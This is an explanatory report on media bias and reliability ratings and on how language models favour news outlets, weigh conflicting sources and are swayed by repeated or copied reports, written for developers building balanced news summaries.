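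Outlet labels describe the average slant of many articles well. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) collected coverage of 9,982 news events from AllSides and had ChatGPT score the articles' slant. The average scores followed the order of the outlets' labels, from left to centre to right.

Outlet ratings are much less reliable for a single article. Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Think It's Biased?*, had 663 Americans each read one of 190 articles as plain text, without pictures or layout. The correlation between how liberal or conservative an article seemed to readers and its AllSides rating was 0.445, so the rating accounted for about 20% of the variation in how articles seemed (0.445 squared). Some of the rest was noise, because each article averaged only about 3.5 readers. But Spinde and colleagues also chose articles from across the political range, including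 20 from extreme outlets, which should have made the correlation higher than it would be for ordinary news.

The readers also disagreed about how biased an article was. Differences between articles explained only about 20% of the variation in their answers, and differences between readers explained the rest. The readers agreed much more about whether the author supported or opposed the article's subject, with differences between articles explaining 48% of the variation. A system that needs to represent sides may therefore do better to classify articles by the position they support than by how biased they are.

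### Differences within an outlet

The AP's articles vary more than its single label shows. Ad Fontes Media's *AP* lists scores for 25 recent pieces, from +1.67 for a report on Vladimir Putin and an American peace plan to −12 for one on Pam Bondi's departure as attorney general. Four of the 25 fall outside the middle by Ad Fontes' cut-off, all on the left. A system that relied on the outlet's label would use those four as centre sources.

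Rating companies know that a single rating can hide differences within an outlet, so they sometimes rate its parts separately. AllSides rates the New York Times' opinion section Left and its news Lean Left. In 2020, it rated the AP's politics coverage Lean Left while keeping its general news in the centre. Separate ratings help, but they still don't show differences between topics or reporters. Ad Fontes founder Vanessa Otero told Poynter that a graphic has to lose some nuance and that some people would never look at anything more detailed. That is a fair defence of a chart for readers, but software can check every article and doesn't need the same simplification.

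Cunningham (2026), in *What Ratings Miss about the Associated Press Bias*, argues that ratings can overlook bias in which stories an outlet covers and whom it quotes. Ad Fontes and AllSides do consider these choices. AllSides' panel noted that the sections on the AP's website included immigration and abortion but not crime or the national debt. But both companies then combine everything into one number. An article can get −6 for using loaded words or for leaving out one side's reasons. The omission is worse for a summary, because a language model can reword a loaded phrase but can't recover an argument that none of its sources reported.

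### Slant on television

Dutta and colleagues found several kinds of slant in 408,464 episodes of television news from Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC, covering January 2013 to March 2025. GPT-4o scored a sample of transcript segments on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and a second model trained on those scores rated the full collection. The scores agreed closely with those of trained human raters.

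The researchers then read GPT-4o's explanations for its scores and identified eight features. Six cover whether a segment supports each party's views, criticises those views, or blames the party for something. The other two are inflammatory language and a focus on facts. A simple formula based on which of the eight were present explained 73% of the variation in the scores.

In that formula, a segment with none of the features scores about 50. Supporting Republican views adds 17.1 points, criticising Democratic views adds 8.6, and blaming Democrats adds 6.8. A segment that only supports Republican views therefore scores about 68, while one that criticises and blames Democrats without supporting Republican views scores about 66. The two scores are almost the same, but a summary could take the right's case from the first segment and only the right's complaints about the left from the second.

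Fox News supported Republican views in 69.8% of its segments and criticised Democratic ones in 61.6%. MSNBC criticised Republican views in 52.5% and supported Democratic ones in 39.3%. A system that chose one segment at random from each channel would therefore find an argument for the right's position more often than one for the left's, even if the two channels were balanced by their distance from the centre.

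The 73% figure is probably too favourable to the eight features, because GPT-4o produced the scores, the explanations the features came from, and the labels for which features were present. When the researchers added human labels, the six party features still pointed in the same direction. Four other models, including Grok and Gemini, also reproduced the main findings. Written news may follow a different pattern, so a developer should test articles before relying on these percentages.

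The scores also varied within each channel. On Fox News, *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and *Special Report With Bret Baier* 68.1. MSNBC's average moved from 46.1 in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020, so a label from the first period would have been badly out of date by the second. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to 50 throughout, partly because they were less partisan on every topic and partly because they spent about three quarters of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous subjects, the least partisan topics on every channel. An outlet can therefore be labelled centre partly because it spends little time on the disputes for which a system would want a centre source.

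### The middle of an American scale

The companies warn readers not to assume that a centre rating is best. Otero and colleagues give four reasons why an article might be rated in the middle. It may take a centrist position, balance arguments from both sides, report facts with little comment, or have nothing to do with politics. Only the second kind is sure to supply both sides' arguments for a summary. AllSides says that a Center rating doesn't mean an outlet is better, and that its ratings don't measure accuracy. MBFC is less careful and calls its middle category "Least Biased".

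Where the centre falls depends on American politics. MBFC says its scale is still mainly tailored to the United States, and it had no information on most of the Brazilian outlets in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*. Ad Fontes has rated more than 140 outlets in other countries since March 2025, and its analysts judge them against each country's own politics. That is sensible within one country, but a German newspaper and an American one with the same score may disagree about a great deal. A summary of an international dispute should use the positions of the governments or groups involved instead of these ratings.

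Ad Fontes' scale also shifts with politicians' positions. If the leaders of both American parties moved right, an outlet whose views stayed the same would appear to move left. The company is phasing out scores more than five years old, which keeps its ratings current but makes it harder to tell whether an outlet or the scale has moved.

A single left-right scale has no good place for people who disagree with their own camp. The Bulwark is a site founded by conservatives opposed to Donald Trump. In December 2025, AllSides used a new review method and moved it from Lean Right to Left, with a score of −3.57. A system using these labels would have used its articles to represent the right one month and the left the next. Neither label fits a conservative argument against a Republican president, and a summary often needs such arguments to show that a dispute doesn't follow party lines. Henry Brechter,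 AllSides' editor in chief, told CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025) that the company's system is "too confined to the left/right binary". AllSides is developing an AI tool called AllStances, which he said might present up to ten positions on an issue.

### Money and complaints from both sides

The rating companies earn money from organisations with a stake in the ratings. AllSides' clients include the AP, Newsweek and Axel Springer, the owner of Politico. The AP's left-leaning rating suggests that being a client doesn't secure a centre rating, but one case can't rule out a subtler influence. AllSides also certifies outlets as balanced, which requires them to score close to zero in both a blind survey and an editorial review. The certificate gives outlets a commercial reason to aim for the middle. Ad Fontes sells its data to advertisers and others, and Otero told CJR that Ground News pays for Ad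 Fontes' ratings. AllSides said that Ground News uses AllSides' ratings without formal permission or payment, and MBFC said it had no agreement with Ground News.

Critics on the left and the right both call Ad Fontes unfair. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, accused the company of favouring left-wing media, partly because it gives high reliability scores to more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. In Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, Otero replies that unequal results don't prove a biased process, just as one country's gymnastics medals don't prove that the judges favoured it. That is correct, but the same reasoning undermines Otero's claim to Poynter that complaints from both ends of the spectrum show the chart works, since a bad chart would also draw them.

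The Media Research Center also objected that the company's analysts reach a single score 99% of the time, and took this as a sign of enforced conformity. Otero answered that they only have to come within eight points of each other. That margin is generous for an article at −30, and it matters more near the centre, where the whole middle category covers only twelve points. Analysts can also change their scores after hearing from colleagues, so the 99% figure is a poor measure of how often people with different politics agree independently.

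Analysts at Ad Fontes see each article as it appears online, including the outlet's name, so the outlet's reputation for leaning one way may influence the score. The company could test for this by giving new panels the same articles without names or branding and comparing their first scores, before any discussion. If left-leaning and right-leaning analysts still agreed, that would be much better evidence of fairness than the number of complaints from either side.

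## How outlets are rated for reliability

Lean ratings don't measure accuracy, so a developer can add a reliability floor, the minimum reliability rating an outlet must have before the system may use it. Ad Fontes and MBFC rate outlets for both reliability and lean. NewsGuard specialises in reliability and rates more than 35,000 news sources.

### What the ratings measure

NewsGuard scores each outlet out of 100 points on nine criteria. It calls the criteria apolitical and says it weights them by importance (*Website Rating Process and Criteria*). *NewsGuard's nine-criteria, 100-point scoring system constitutes formal source reliability tiering* (2026) lists the weights of the five criteria that concern reporting. These total 75 points, leaving 25 for the other four.

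| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Four transparency criteria combined | 25 |

To earn the transparency points, an outlet must disclose its ownership and financing, show who is in charge and any conflicts of interest, label advertising and give information about its reporters.

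NewsGuard gives an outlet all of a criterion's points or none, and 60 points is a pass (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022, *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*). In 2024, NewsGuard decided that the New York Times did not separate opinion clearly enough from fact, and lowered the newspaper's score from 100 to 87.5.

All-or-nothing scoring can produce odd results near the pass mark. An outlet that repeatedly publishes false content and gathers information carelessly fails the two heaviest criteria and loses 40 points, but it can still pass with exactly 60. A small local site that reports accurately could score only 50 because it has no corrections policy, mixes news with opinion and discloses nothing about itself. Few outlets will match either case, but a system given only the total can't determine which criteria an outlet failed.

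Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) sorts outlets into six levels of factual reporting, which UNC's *Methods and Data* lists as Very High, High, Mostly Factual, Mixed, Low and Very Low. The levels depend partly on failed fact checks, poor sourcing and one-sidedness. NewsGuard has no separate criterion for one-sidedness. According to MBFC's *About This Data*, a Mostly Factual outlet is usually solid but may be one-sided. This is awkward for a summary of a dispute, because an outlet that argues one side's case accurately can be excluded for arguing only that side.

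Ad Fontes Media's *White Paper* (2021) describes a reliability scale from 0 to 64, divided into eight bands of eight points. Ad Fontes bases an outlet's reliability score, like its lean score, on a sample of what the outlet publishes, whereas a quarter of NewsGuard's score depends on transparency.

### Where to put the floor

To apply a reliability floor, a system looks up each article's outlet and drops the article if the outlet scores too low. NewsGuard (2026) says its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, uses only the 12,000 sources that the company rates as generally reliable, about a third of the more than 36,000 it has rated. The sources it keeps include opinion sites from across the political spectrum, newsletters by single authors, think tanks and local governments.

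NewsGuard launched the chatbot in June 2026 and extended it to the UK, France, Italy, Germany and Austria in September (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*). NewsGuard shares revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites, so its minimum reliability rating also affects which publishers get paid.

The share of outlets that qualify as reliable depends heavily on the minimum MBFC rating required. Of the 10,808 sources MBFC has reviewed, about 50% are rated High or better, about 60% Mostly Factual or better, and about 86% Mixed or better. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, an academic study, used the most lenient of these cut-offs, counting only Low and Very Low outlets as unreliable. That is reasonable for measuring how often people visit very poor sites, but a news summary probably needs a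 higher minimum, since outlets rated Mixed have failed some fact checks or are significantly one-sided.

Any minimum score also separates outlets with nearly equal scores. NewsGuard used to show readers a red mark for scores below 60 and a green one for the rest, but its *Note to Users* explains that it now shows the exact score. A system with a minimum of 60 would use an outlet that scores 61 and ignore one that scores 59, even though a reader who sees both scores can tell they are almost the same.

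Fox News has been close to that line. NewsGuard gave it 57 in September 2022. If the weights were the same then, at most 25 of the 43 points it lost could have come from the transparency criteria, so it must have failed at least one of the five reporting criteria. Passing that one would have raised its score to at least 67. A single yes-or-no judgement could therefore determine whether a summary used the largest right-leaning news outlet in the United States.

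### How well the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. NewsGuard's was the largest, with 8,178 sites, followed by those of Lasser and colleagues (4,767), MBFC (3,216), Ad Fontes (283) and a group of professional fact-checkers (60). The sixth set, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites.

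The correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Some of the weakest are probably low because the researchers had to give a perfect score to every site missing from the Iffy index, including whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers scored at zero. A developer who treats every outlet missing from a blocklist as reliable would make the same mistake.

The scores below come from the researchers, who put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column combines every set of ratings except NewsGuard's.

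| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Raw Story | not published | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Newsmax | not published | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

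A system that requires a reliability score of at least 0.60 would include both Fox News and the left-leaning site Common Dreams if it used Ad Fontes' scores. It would include Common Dreams but not Fox News with MBFC's scores, and neither with the fact-checkers' scores. The raters broadly agree that the New York Times is more reliable than Newsmax, but the choice of rater changes which outlets can represent the left and the right.

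A score of 0.60 means something different on each scale, which is part of the problem. The fact-checkers rated 80% of their sites below 0.60, while Ad Fontes rated only 29% of its sites below it. Setting the floor at the same percentile in each set wouldn't fix this, because the fact-checkers' 60 sites included many poor ones. A developer who changes rating companies therefore has to choose the floor again, ideally by looking at the outlets just above and below it.

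Raters' scores also tend to correlate more highly when the outlets vary widely in reliability. Almost any competent rater will put Reuters above Infowars, a conspiracy site, and such pairs raise the correlation. A minimum reliability score depends on much finer distinctions, so the raters' agreement on a few dozen outlets near the cut-off would be more informative than a correlation across thousands.

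Lin and colleagues also produced combined scores for 11,520 sites. Most raters covered only a small part of the list, so many of the ratings behind the scores are estimates from a statistical model. The researchers then extracted the component that the ratings had most in common, which explained 68% of the variation. Combining raters reduces the influence of any one company's quirks, but the researchers point out that a bias shared by all the raters would remain.

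Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* averages ratings from dozens of lists to cover 24,118 sites. Science Feedback recommends sorting sites into five bands instead of relying on exact scores. The "generally reliable" band starts at 0.6, so a system that used it as a minimum would still accept a site scoring 0.61 and reject one scoring 0.59.

Pratelli and Petrocchi looked at whether raters pass and fail the same sites, which is closer to how a reliability floor works. They compared NewsGuard's ratings of 31 Italian news sites with those of the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that estimates a site's risk of spreading disinformation. The two raters agreed on 24 sites, passing 20 and failing four. NewsGuard passed the other seven, but the index failed them.

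The two raters agreed on 77% of the sites, but they would have agreed on about 61% if they had picked their 27 and 20 passes out of the 31 at random. Their disagreements all ran in the same direction, which suggests that the index had a stricter pass mark as well as different criteria. The raters mostly agreed about the reporting, such as whether headlines matched articles. They differed more on whether sites disclosed their ownership, funding and editorial independence, which should have been easier to check. Pratelli and Petrocchi suspect that the annotators applied the rules differently.

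### More low ratings on the right

Requiring the same minimum reliability score for every outlet may remove more outlets from the right than from the left. The best recent evidence is *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025), which covers 10,966,502 posts with links to news sites. The posts are mostly from January 2024 and came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The researchers took each site's quality rating from the combined scores of Lin and colleagues and used GPT-4o to estimate its political lean.

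The more right-leaning the news shared on a platform was, the lower its average quality, with a correlation of −0.93. That is very strong, but it comes from only seven platforms, three of which (Truth Social, Gab and GETTR) mostly attract right-leaning users. It also reflects only what people shared, and users could share the weakest outlets on their side even if that side had many good ones. Mosleh and colleagues found that users of the right-leaning platforms also shared more high-quality right-leaning sources than users elsewhere.

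The ratings of individual outlets are more relevant to a floor, and they show a similar gap. Among the most-shared sites, Breitbart, The Federalist and The Epoch Times, all on the right, had quality scores near 0.25. Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Telegraph were near 0.5, the Guardian and the New York Times were near 0.75, and the BBC, Reuters and the AP were near 1.

A floor of 0.60 on the combined scores would also remove several left-leaning outlets, including Daily Kos (0.41) and MSNBC (0.59). But it would leave the Guardian, HuffPost and the Washington Post, which all score above 0.70. The right has fewer large outlets at that level. The Wall Street Journal is one candidate, but AllSides rates its news pages as centre, so a system could apply the reliability and bias ratings correctly and still find few articles to represent the right.

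Popularity is a poor measure of reliability because it slightly favours weaker sources. When the same user posted links to both the lowest-quality and highest-quality sites, the links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and shares. The pattern held on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it.

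### Whether the raters are biased

The gap could mean that right-leaning outlets are less reliable on average, that raters are harder on them, or both. Mosleh and colleagues can't tell which from their own data, because their quality scores come from the raters whose fairness is in question.

Mosleh and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated news sites. If experts marked conservative outlets down for their politics, a group with as many Republicans as Democrats should disagree with the experts. They report that the groups' ratings correlated very highly with those of professional fact-checkers and NewsGuard. They also cite work in which balanced groups' ratings showed a similar gap between the sites that conservatives and liberals shared.

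This is good evidence against the claim that experts invented the gap, but a balanced average doesn't guarantee that the parties agree. Suppose Democrats give mainstream outlets 0.9 and conservative ones 0.1, while Republicans give every outlet 0.5. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, even though Republicans saw no difference. Republicans' ratings alone would therefore be a better test. Ordinary people may also judge many sites by reputation, which they could have picked up from the same sources as the experts.

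Conservative critics often point to particular scores. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) reports that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax. He also notes that NewsGuard co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax.

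The comparison with China Daily is a fair criticism of adding up points for different virtues, because an outlet can earn some of those points without reporting independently. It matters less when the total is used only as a floor, because NewsGuard gave Newsmax 20 in December 2024, a third of the 60 it would need. Newsmax scored no higher than 0.50 in any of the other five sets of ratings that Lin and colleagues compared, so the low score is not peculiar to NewsGuard.

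Another complaint is that raters are too lenient towards mainstream outlets. In 2022, USA Today removed more than 20 articles after finding that a reporter had fabricated sources, but NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today's Perfect Score Unchanged* (2022) reported that the paper kept its 100 points. The paper deserves credit for correcting its errors, but a full 18 points for responsible reporting is hard to justify after more than 20 articles with invented sources. A rater who gives familiar outlets the benefit of the doubt could produce a partisan gap even while applying the same written rules to every outlet.

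NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* says that analysts sign a pledge of nonpartisanship, ask publishers for comment and have several colleagues review each rating. Brill's co-founder, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal who wrote conservative opinion columns. These facts make deliberate bias less likely, but they can't show that two outlets with similar faults get the same score. A blind test like the one suggested for Ad Fontes, with matched articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, would check this directly.

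The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain near the floor, where several large conservative outlets score. A developer can reduce the problem by using ratings on individual criteria, which NewsGuard supplies along with the total. When Nieman Lab (2018) looked at Fox News' rating, the outlet failed on corrections, ownership and disclosure of who was in charge, but passed on false content and responsible reporting. A floor based only on false content and responsible reporting would have admitted Fox News in 2018, and it would be easier to defend to conservative readers than one that excluded an outlet over its disclosures.

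### NewsGuard and the US government

The argument over NewsGuard's fairness has also led to a legal dispute. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, demanded the company's records, including those on its methods and customers. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers, using lists from organisations such as NewsGuard.

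The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages but sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the demand was retaliation for its journalism. Its evidence included statements by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had accused the company of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media and of seeming to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) sides with NewsGuard and treats its ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment.

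In March, Ferguson rejected the charge in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that the demand to NewsGuard was one of seventeen outstanding in a broad investigation, and that the other recipients had not published the same journalism. He described his earlier statements as ordinary remarks about enforcement priorities.

The following month, the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis settled with the FTC. The settlement bars them from steering advertisers' money according to publishers' journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. An earlier order placed similar limits on the advertising group Omnicom. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records. NewsGuard said this did not help because the settlement made it harder to sell ratings to agencies.

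A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing in October 2026 the appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. But in August 2025 a judge blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that retaliation was likely its cause (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

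These cases concern free speech and competition law, so a ruling for either side wouldn't show whether the ratings are accurate. The limits on advertising agencies don't stop an AI company from using the ratings. But in November 2024 Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, sent technology companies a letter accusing NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". A developer who relies on one rating company may be drawn into the dispute, and could reduce that risk by combining several raters and publishing the minimum rating a source needs.

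### Ratings inside chatbots

Reliability ratings can affect AI answers during training, when the model chooses sources, or after it has written its answer. According to Sibarium, NewsGuard began offering its data to AI companies in February 2023 and suggested that they use it to train models. Users would find it hard to detect the influence of ratings used in training. A minimum rating like the one in NewsGuard AI is easier to inspect because the company can state the rule and list the outlets.

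NewsGuard's browser extension has worked inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026. It places a score beside each source the chatbot cites, with a link to a longer report on the outlet (NewsGuard, 2026). In the company's example, ChatGPT cites TASS, a Russian state news agency, and the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 with a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension covers more than 13,000 news and information sites.

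Only people who subscribe to the extension see these scores. The announcement doesn't mention any change by OpenAI or Google to how their chatbots choose sources, so a low score appears only after the model has used the article. The label also can't show how much of the answer came from that article, so the reader would see the same score of 15 whether TASS supplied one date or the whole account of a battle.

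Experiments on whether labels change behaviour have had mixed results. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which quality labels on social media posts discouraged people from sharing false claims. NewsGuard, which sells labels, reviewed research in *Fighting Misinformation with Journalism, not Algorithms* (2021) and presented them as more effective than descriptions from Wikipedia. In an experiment published in Science Advances in 2022, Kevin Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to install NewsGuard's extension. The average quality of the news people visited did not measurably improve, and their belief in false claims did not fall, but those who had relied most on unreliable sites moved somewhat towards better ones.

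These results are compatible, because someone about to share a post may stop when they see a warning label, while most people browsing the web already visit few unreliable sites and have little to change. Chatbot users have usually read the answer before they look at its sources, so an experiment on chatbots should test whether a low score makes readers doubt the sentences that depend on the source, as well as whether they click on it less often.

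## Which outlets language models favour unprompted

A language model can favour some outlets even if the developer gives it no ratings. This can affect which articles it chooses and which facts it repeats. A model's preferences come from its training, so researchers have to infer them from its choices, whereas rating companies publish their methods.

*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that older versions of ChatGPT and Claude cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN most, and rarely cited Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner. Citation counts alone don't show whether the models favoured the outlets themselves or the content of their articles. When a chatbot searches the web, its citations also depend on which outlets block its crawler.

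### The same story under different names

To separate the effect of an outlet's name from that of its content, researchers keep the content the same and change the name attached to it. They also show the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six companies this way. They had ChatGPT write 25 pairs of short news articles, in which both articles covered the same event in different words. They then labelled the articles with the names of real outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. Each model played a news editor and picked the article it would publish "based on journalistic standards". For each outlet, the researchers calculated:

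preference percentage = 100 × comparisons won ÷ comparisons entered

A model with no preference would give every outlet about 50%. The table shows the standard deviation of the percentages, which measures how widely they spread around that figure. The "outlets only" column comes from a separate test in which the models ranked pairs of outlets by name, without seeing any articles. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

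| Model | Parameters (billions) | Outlets only | Choosing articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | not published | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 4 | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | not published | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 8 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 8 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
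| Mistral-Nemo | 12 | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 8 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

A model that always followed one strict ranking of all 60 outlets would have a spread of about 29. Nine of the twelve models came close to that when they saw only the names. Their preferences were weaker when they chose between articles, but a spread of 20 is still large, since it means that a typical outlet won about 70% or 30% of its comparisons even though the content was the same.

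Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. Their results for Llama, Qwen and Phi support this, but Mistral-Nemo had a narrower spread than Ministral-8B, which is a smaller model. Later training also matters, since DeepSeek-Llama and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model, yet one had almost no preference and the other had a strong one.

Models with strong preferences mostly ranked the outlets in a similar order. If a developer uses a second model to check the first one's choices, it may therefore share the first one's preferences.

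The form of an outlet's name can also affect a model's preference. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the AP's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in only 53% when given its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that a site could also get a model to favour it by imitating a well-known outlet's name.

### Swapping the labels on real articles

Khan and colleagues next used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, they gave the model one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, and had it choose one to publish. They varied the order of the articles and ran the test under six conditions.

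In the first condition they hid the outlets' names, and in the second they showed them. In the third they showed the names and added the instruction "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". In the other three they swapped the names between two political leanings at a time. In the left-right swap, for example, a Fox News article could appear under the New York Times' name and a New York Times article under Fox News's, while the centre article kept its own outlet's name.

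Showing outlet names substantially changed most models' choices, and so did swapping them. Most models favoured left-leaning and centre outlets, and they still chose those names when the articles shown under them came from right-leaning outlets. The names added to a skew against right-leaning stories but did not account for all of it. A developer who tested a model only with the correct names shown might conclude that it is biased against conservative arguments, when much of the effect comes from the names.

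Telling the models not to be biased did little to reduce their preference for left and centre outlets, and in some cases increased it. The models did respond to other instructions. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time by default and 70% when told to prioritise price.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) found a similar contrast when models chose between products from different online shops. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices changed their choices by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced their preference for the other shop by 7 to 23 points. Telling a model what to look for seems to work better than telling it what to ignore. A news system could, for instance, ask the model for the article that quotes the most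 people directly affected instead of telling it to ignore the publisher.

The AllSides test has two weaknesses. Asking for the article with the best journalistic standards encourages a model to consider the outlet's reputation, so asking for the clearest statement of one side's case might produce a smaller effect. Swapping labels can also create a mismatch between outlet and argument, and a model may mark down a left-leaning article labelled Fox News partly for that reason. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses a similar experiment, in which DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence, but 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". The model explained that it expected a Chinese person to share the Chinese government's position.

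If so, this could also disadvantage real articles that break with their outlet's usual politics, such as a conservative site's argument against ending Florida's vaccine mandates.

### When sources contradict each other

Source preference can still affect a summary after the system has chosen its articles, because the model has to decide what to write when the articles disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, such as two different nationalities for the same person. The people, places, products and sources were fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of them.

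The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose fact A over fact B with no sources named. They then named a source for each fact and measured again. The source preference (SP) is the difference:

SP = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model chooses A with a probability of 50% when it sees no sources. If that rises to 65% when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media user, SP is 15 percentage points in the newspaper's favour. Schuster and colleagues averaged SP over all pairs, with each pair in both orders.

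Overall, the 13 models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by named individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation, which could put a small local paper at a disadvantage on a story it broke. Most models slightly preferred newspapers from the same place as the subject, which would partly offset this.

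This ranking is risky when the government is a party to the dispute. In Florida, state officials made the announcement, so a model that favours official sources might repeat their description of the law instead of a reporter's correction.

### Repetition and copied reports

Repetition can overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues started with a government agency contradicting a single social media user, then strengthened the user's side in three ways. Adding a second user's name to the same passage moved the average result by only 6 points, and the agency stayed ahead. Repeating the passage moved it by 34 points under a second user's name and by 30 under the first user's name, and in both cases every model favoured social media over the agency. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second user.

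Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to resist repetition. They kept the original model as a teacher and trained a copy of it, the student, to minimise:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

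D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer a prompt that contains repeated text the way the teacher answered the same prompt without that text.

The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source was paired with an unattributed claim. It also kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. It worked on government and social media sources even though the training examples used only newspapers and individuals. But the researchers trained only one small model, and the facts were in tables, which are much easier to compare than news articles.

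Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many matching articles. Most copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication deals.

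Metales and colleagues then showed four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Phi-4's acceptance rate rose from 21% to 90%, but it was lower with ten copies than with three, so more copies don't always increase acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, which left little room for copies to raise the rate.

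Gemini 2.5 Pro handled copies better. With copies, it accepted 76% of claims, up from 64%, a change small enough to be chance. It accepted none when a note explained that all three reports came from one wire story. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording, and 36% when a note said they were rewrites of one story. None of the four models accepted more claims when the copies carried the names of Reuters, the AP and BBC News than when they carried the names of invented outlets.

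The two studies partly disagree. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims in the test by Metales and colleagues when all three copies came from one outlet, but repetition from a single source was enough to sway it in the test by Schuster and colleagues. One test asked whether a claim was true and the other asked for a choice between two answers, which may explain the difference.

Copies of the same report can make a summary look more balanced than it is. If a left, a centre and a right outlet all publish the same AP report on Florida, a system that takes one article from each gets the same account three times. The model may then treat that account as confirmed by all sides.

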